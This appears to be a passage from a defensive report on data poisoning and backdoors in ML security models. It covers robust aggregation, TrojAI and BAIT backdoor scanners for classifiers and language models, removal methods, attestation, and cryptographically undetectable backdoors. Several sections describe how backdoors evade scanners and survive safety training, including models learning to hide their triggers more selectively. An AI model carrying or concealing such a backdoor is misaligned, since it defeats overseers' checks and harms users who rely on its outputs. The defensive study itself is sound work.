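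The agencies also consider an abrupt change in a model's behaviour more likely to indicate an attack than a gradual one. But a backdoor may cause no visible change, and the intruder in the earlier example raised an employee's "normal" uploads slowly, which would look like ordinary drift.

### During training: limiting each contributor's influence

A few poisoned examples can do a lot of damage if nothing limits their influence. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, in which a single poisoned example raised the error rate to between 15% and 20%.

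One remedy is to divide the training files into groups, train a separate model on each group and let the models vote. Suppose there are 1,000 groups, and 700 models classify a file as malicious while 300 classify it as harmless. Each poisoned training file belongs to one group, so it can change at most one vote. An attacker with 199 poisoned files could reduce the majority only to 501 against 499. This limit holds only if a fixed rule assigns files to groups, so that adding one file doesn't move others.

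The agencies recommend combining several models for a similar reason, but this helps only if the models learn from different data. Each of the 1,000 models learns from only 0.1% of the files, so it will miss more threats. The guarantee also covers only small attacks. An attacker with 6,000 poisoned files, 1% of the data in Severi and colleagues' main test, could get poisoned files into every group.

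#### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

In federated learning, the server can limit the size of each update. In the earlier example, where nine participants sent 0.1 and an attacker sent 10, a limit of 0.2 would cut the mean from 1.09 to 0.11. The server can also replace the mean with a rule less sensitive to extreme values. The median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, while Krum compares whole updates.

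Let *n* be the number of participants and *f* the number of dishonest ones the server is set to tolerate. For each update, Krum adds up the squared distances from that update to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours. It then keeps only the update with the smallest total. Krum's guarantee holds only if *n* is at least 2*f* + 3.

| Rule | What the server uses | Dishonest participants tolerated out of 10 | Out of 100 |
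|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average of all updates | 0 | 0 |
| Median | The middle value of each parameter | 4 | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | The average after removing the *f* highest and *f* lowest values | 4 | 49 |
| Krum | The one update closest to its neighbours | 3 | 48 |

"Tolerated" means that attackers can still move the result, but only by a limited amount. Suppose five honest participants send −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and two dishonest ones each send 1,000. The median rises from 0 to 0.5. If the honest participants had sent −0.01, −0.005, 0, 0.005 and 0.01, the same attack would have raised it only to 0.005. The more the honest participants' data differ, the further an attacker can move the result, and the attacker can push in the same direction every round.

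Robust rules can also discard honest information. If three of ten banks see a new kind of fraud and send an update of 1 while the other seven send 0, the median is 0, and the shared model learns nothing about the fraud. Krum has a further weakness in large models because it measures distance across all parameters together, so an update can stay close to its neighbours overall and still change a few parameters a lot.

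### After training: searching the model for a backdoor

A buyer who receives only a finished model can't inspect its training data. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, designed its TrojAI programme for this situation. From 2020, teams built scanners and submitted them to NIST, which ran them on models the teams hadn't seen. The final report, by Reese and colleagues, describes two main approaches.

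The first, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is fast and works best on small models, or when the defender has a clean original to compare with. On large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect.

The second, trigger reconstruction, was arguably the more successful. The scanner searches for a small trigger *t* that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many inputs:

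minimise over *t* the average of *L*(*f*(*x* with *t*; θ), *y*ₐ) + λ × (size of *t*),

where *y*ₐ is the suspected target answer and λ is the penalty for large triggers. If a tiny *t* works for one answer while every other answer needs a large one, the model is suspicious.

Searching for a planted trigger is nearly the same as an attacker's search for camouflage that works on every file, which helps to explain the false alarms. The video-game text that got malware past Cylance's scanner would probably have looked like a planted trigger, though nobody had planted it. Such weaknesses, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans", arise when a model learns a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. A model's owner may still want to know about them, because attackers can exploit them too.

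#### Detection and false alarms in TrojAI

TrojAI's main measure was the ROC-AUC, the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The ROC-AUC doesn't measure how many false alarms a buyer would get, so the last column of the table gives an estimate. It assumes that the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width and that the buyer wants to catch 90% of backdoors. The table shows the best results that the teams' reconstruction methods achieved in six rounds.

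| Models scanned | ROC-AUC | Estimated share of clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 0.91 | 27% |
| Text sentiment classifiers, March 2021 | 0.95 | 15% |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.93 | 21% |
| Android app classifiers, November 2023 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.71 | 69% |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – |

The two rounds on apps and network traffic are closest to the systems discussed here. A buyer could use the scanner from the apps round, but the one from the network traffic round would reject most of the clean models.

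About half of the models in several of these tests had backdoors, so a scanner that scored well could still raise mostly false alarms where backdoors are rare. For example, if a company checks 1,000 downloaded models and only one has a backdoor, a scanner that flags 2% of clean models will raise about 20 false alarms and probably one true one.

Scanners also tended to work best on models from the round they were tuned for. When NIST ran image scanners from one round on models from another, many did much worse. Combining scanners from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team.

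#### Scanning language models

Any phrase can be the trigger for a backdoor in a language model, so a scanner can't try them all. BAIT, by researchers from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, looks for the planted reply instead. Because a backdoored model was trained to give a fixed reply, seeing the first word of that reply after an ordinary prompt makes it assign an unusually high probability to the second word, then to the third, and so on. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and checks whether this pattern appears.

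BAIT's developers tested it on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Three were OpenAI models accessible only through the company's interface. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods the developers adapted. Under the assumption used in the table, 0.98 would mean flagging about 5% of clean models. BAIT also achieved the perfect score in TrojAI's April 2024 round.

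Those results cover backdoors with a fixed reply, typically a sentence of 5 to 20 words. An attacker who wants a security assistant to answer "harmless" needs only that one ordinary word, so there is no distinctive chain to find. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code may have no fixed reply.

Less reliable backdoors can be harder to detect too. For the April 2024 round, the organisers had used only models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues report a later test on 12 models with weaker triggers. Of four scanners that had scored a perfect 1.00, the worst dropped to roughly the level of guessing. In a similar test on older question-answering models, the typical scanner's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. A weak trigger may still be enough for an attacker, because one that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten tries.

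Despite the perfect scores, traditional detection methods are obsolete, according to the report, because today's language models are so large and new triggers are so subtle. TrojAI didn't test language models with more than about 7 billion parameters.

#### Looking at activations

Activation analysis examines a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. If a developer still has the training data, the activations of poisoned examples may form a separate group, even when the examples themselves look ordinary. Reese and colleagues tested simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the activations of 40 language models. The probes recognised an active backdoor with a median ROC-AUC of 0.993. They usually reached full accuracy by about the fourth layer, so software could in principle stop the model before it answered.

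However, the researchers trained the probes on inputs containing the trigger, which a defender normally doesn't have. The probes' scores also depended on where the attacker placed the planted reply when training the backdoor, averaging 0.998 when it came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

### Removing a backdoor

Once a scanner has reconstructed a trigger, the developer can train the model to ignore it. In one test on text classifiers, this cut the backdoor's success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. Without a trigger, the developer has to remove the backdoor without knowing what activates it. Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, since some of them may serve only the backdoor, and fine-tuning then repairs the damage to the model's performance on its real task. A method called SEAM trains the model on random labels to erase both its task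 and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small clean dataset.

TrojAI scored removal by what it called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the backdoor's success removed) × (share of ordinary performance kept).

A repair that cuts a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.72, because it removes 80% of the backdoor's success and keeps 90% of the accuracy (0.8 × 0.9). On image classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52. A method that compared each input's activations with those of 300 reference images, and corrected them when needed, scored 0.94 or 0.97 (the report gives both figures). Its developers trained it on 288 similar models, half of them backdoored, and few buyers could collect such a set.

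The best entry for language models shown in the report scored only 0.52. The first factor in the score counts as 1 for clean models, so a method that changes nothing gets full marks on them. If half the models were clean and the score averages over all of them, that method would score 0.5. Two other entries reduced the models' accuracy to about 25% or less on a multiple-choice test with four options, which is no better than guessing.

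Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe experiments in which backdoors survived it. In these experiments, adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so the backdoor appeared to be gone when it had only become more selective. The researchers conclude that removing backdoors completely is still an unsolved problem.

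### Signatures, rebuilding and attestation

A developer can sign a finished model so that the customer's software can check the signature before loading the file. A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the file since it was signed, but it does not prove that the model was clean at the time. If an attacker added a backdoor by altering the training code before the company signed the model, the signature would still be valid.

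Customers also have to check whose key signed the model. Someone could publish an altered model under a name one letter different from the original developer's and sign it with their own key, and the signature would be valid.

Reproducible builds can reveal tampering during the build step, before the software is signed. Two teams build from the same source code and settings on separate machines, then compare the results bit by bit. This works well for compiled software. Training a model is harder to reproduce, because it uses random numbers and because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Repeating the training also takes as much computation as the original run.

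Hardware attestation checks the computer that runs the model. A chip hashes the software and model as they load, then signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer built into it. Another computer can then reject the detector if the hashes don't match an approved list. Error-correcting memory guards against flipped bits by storing extra bits, typically 8 for every 64.

| Check | Tampering it catches | Tampering it misses |
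|---|---|---|
| Signed model file | Changes made after signing | A backdoor planted before signing |
| Reproducible build | A build machine that alters the output | Poison in data or code that both teams use |
| Hardware attestation | Unapproved software or models at start-up | Backdoors in approved ones; later changes in memory |
| Error-correcting memory | Single flipped bits | Some multiple flips in one group; an intruder's ordinary writes to memory |

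Periodically hashing the parameters in memory would cover some of these gaps, as long as the intruder hasn't also altered the program that checks the hashes.

TrojAI left out backdoors in a network's structure because a buyer can compare the structure with the published design, which Reese and colleagues call relatively straightforward. A program should make that comparison, because developers often fail to recognise such backdoors by eye.

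### Backdoors that no scanner can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. It gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key, which lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

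A backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *T*,

P(*T* flags a backdoored model) − P(*T* flags a clean model)

is negligibly different from zero. Any practical scanner would then have a ROC-AUC of almost exactly 0.5.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe two kinds of backdoor. The first, which can be added to any model, checks the input for a concealed, valid digital signature and changes the model's answer when it finds one. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can find an input on which the altered model and the original differ, so tests that only submit inputs and observe outputs cannot detect the backdoor. Someone who can read the model might still notice the added check.

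The other kind of backdoor stays hidden even from someone who inspects all the parameters and training data. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the real data, but secretly chooses the random numbers it starts with. The proofs cover two simple kinds of model. For random Fourier features, detecting the backdoor would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, on which cryptographers base encryption meant to resist quantum computers. For a random network with one hidden layer, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random network of connections.

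If these assumptions hold, nobody can build an efficient scanner that works on every model. It is also harder to certify that a model resists camouflage, because an attacker could produce a model that looks identical to a robust one but lets every input be disguised.

TrojAI's successes against backdoors planted by ordinary methods don't contradict the theorem, because it doesn't show that every backdoor is undetectable. The theorem also doesn't show that attackers can plant the stronger kind in the deep networks that most detectors use. Goldwasser and colleagues leave other training methods as an open question.

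They also consider ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. A customer could supply the random numbers used in training, or demand proof that the company chose them fairly. This works when the company provides only computing power, but is much harder when it also designs the training. Further training may not help, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can help if the customer knows how large the attacker's changes will be, but an attacker who knows about the noise can plan around it.

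#### Removal without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. The method never runs the model directly on the suspicious input.

If the correct score *g* is linear, then *g*(*x*) = *g*(*x* + *r*) − *g*(*r*) for any *r*. The defender picks *r* at random, so that *r* and *x* + *r* each look like an ordinary input, then runs the model on both and subtracts the scores. If the model is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs, the difference is wrong at most 2% of the time. Taking the median over 15 independent choices of *r* gives a wrong answer less than once in a billion times. The attacker may have corrupted the model's score for *x*, but can't have corrupted its scores for most ordinary inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate.

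Randomised smoothing also runs a model on several altered inputs, but they are all close to *x*. An attacker who trained the model can corrupt its outputs for all inputs near *x*.

The method works only if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. The 2024 paper has proofs for answers close to linear functions, polynomials and some simple logical rules, including shallow decision trees. It also proves that no such method can work without assumptions about the data, and nobody has shown that the difference between malware and harmless software follows a suitable pattern. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that the idea could help with real systems.

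### Recovering from an attack

Deleting poisoned files doesn't repair a model that has already learned from them, because its parameters θ stay the same until someone trains it again. In the invented scanner, 100 poisoned files raised the alarm threshold from 5 to 8. Deleting them leaves the threshold at 8 until the developer recalculates it.

The quickest remedy is usually to roll the model back to a version from before the attack. This requires old versions in storage that the attacker couldn't reach, and a record of when the poison arrived. If it arrived ten weeks ago, the restored scanner won't have been trained on malware that first appeared since then. The operator may have to add temporary rules for the most dangerous recent threats.

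The developer can then retrain the model on trusted data, starting from new parameters or a version that predates the poison. A developer who split the data into 1,000 groups and trained a separate model on each needs to retrain only the models whose groups contained poison. Before retraining, the developer has to replace any altered training code, compiler or hardware.

NSA and its partners warn that a compromised model can affect every model built on it. The poisoned detector may also have labelled files for the next training set, so those labels need rechecking. The repaired detector should rescan everything the poisoned one accepted, because the threat the attacker wanted to get through may already be inside.
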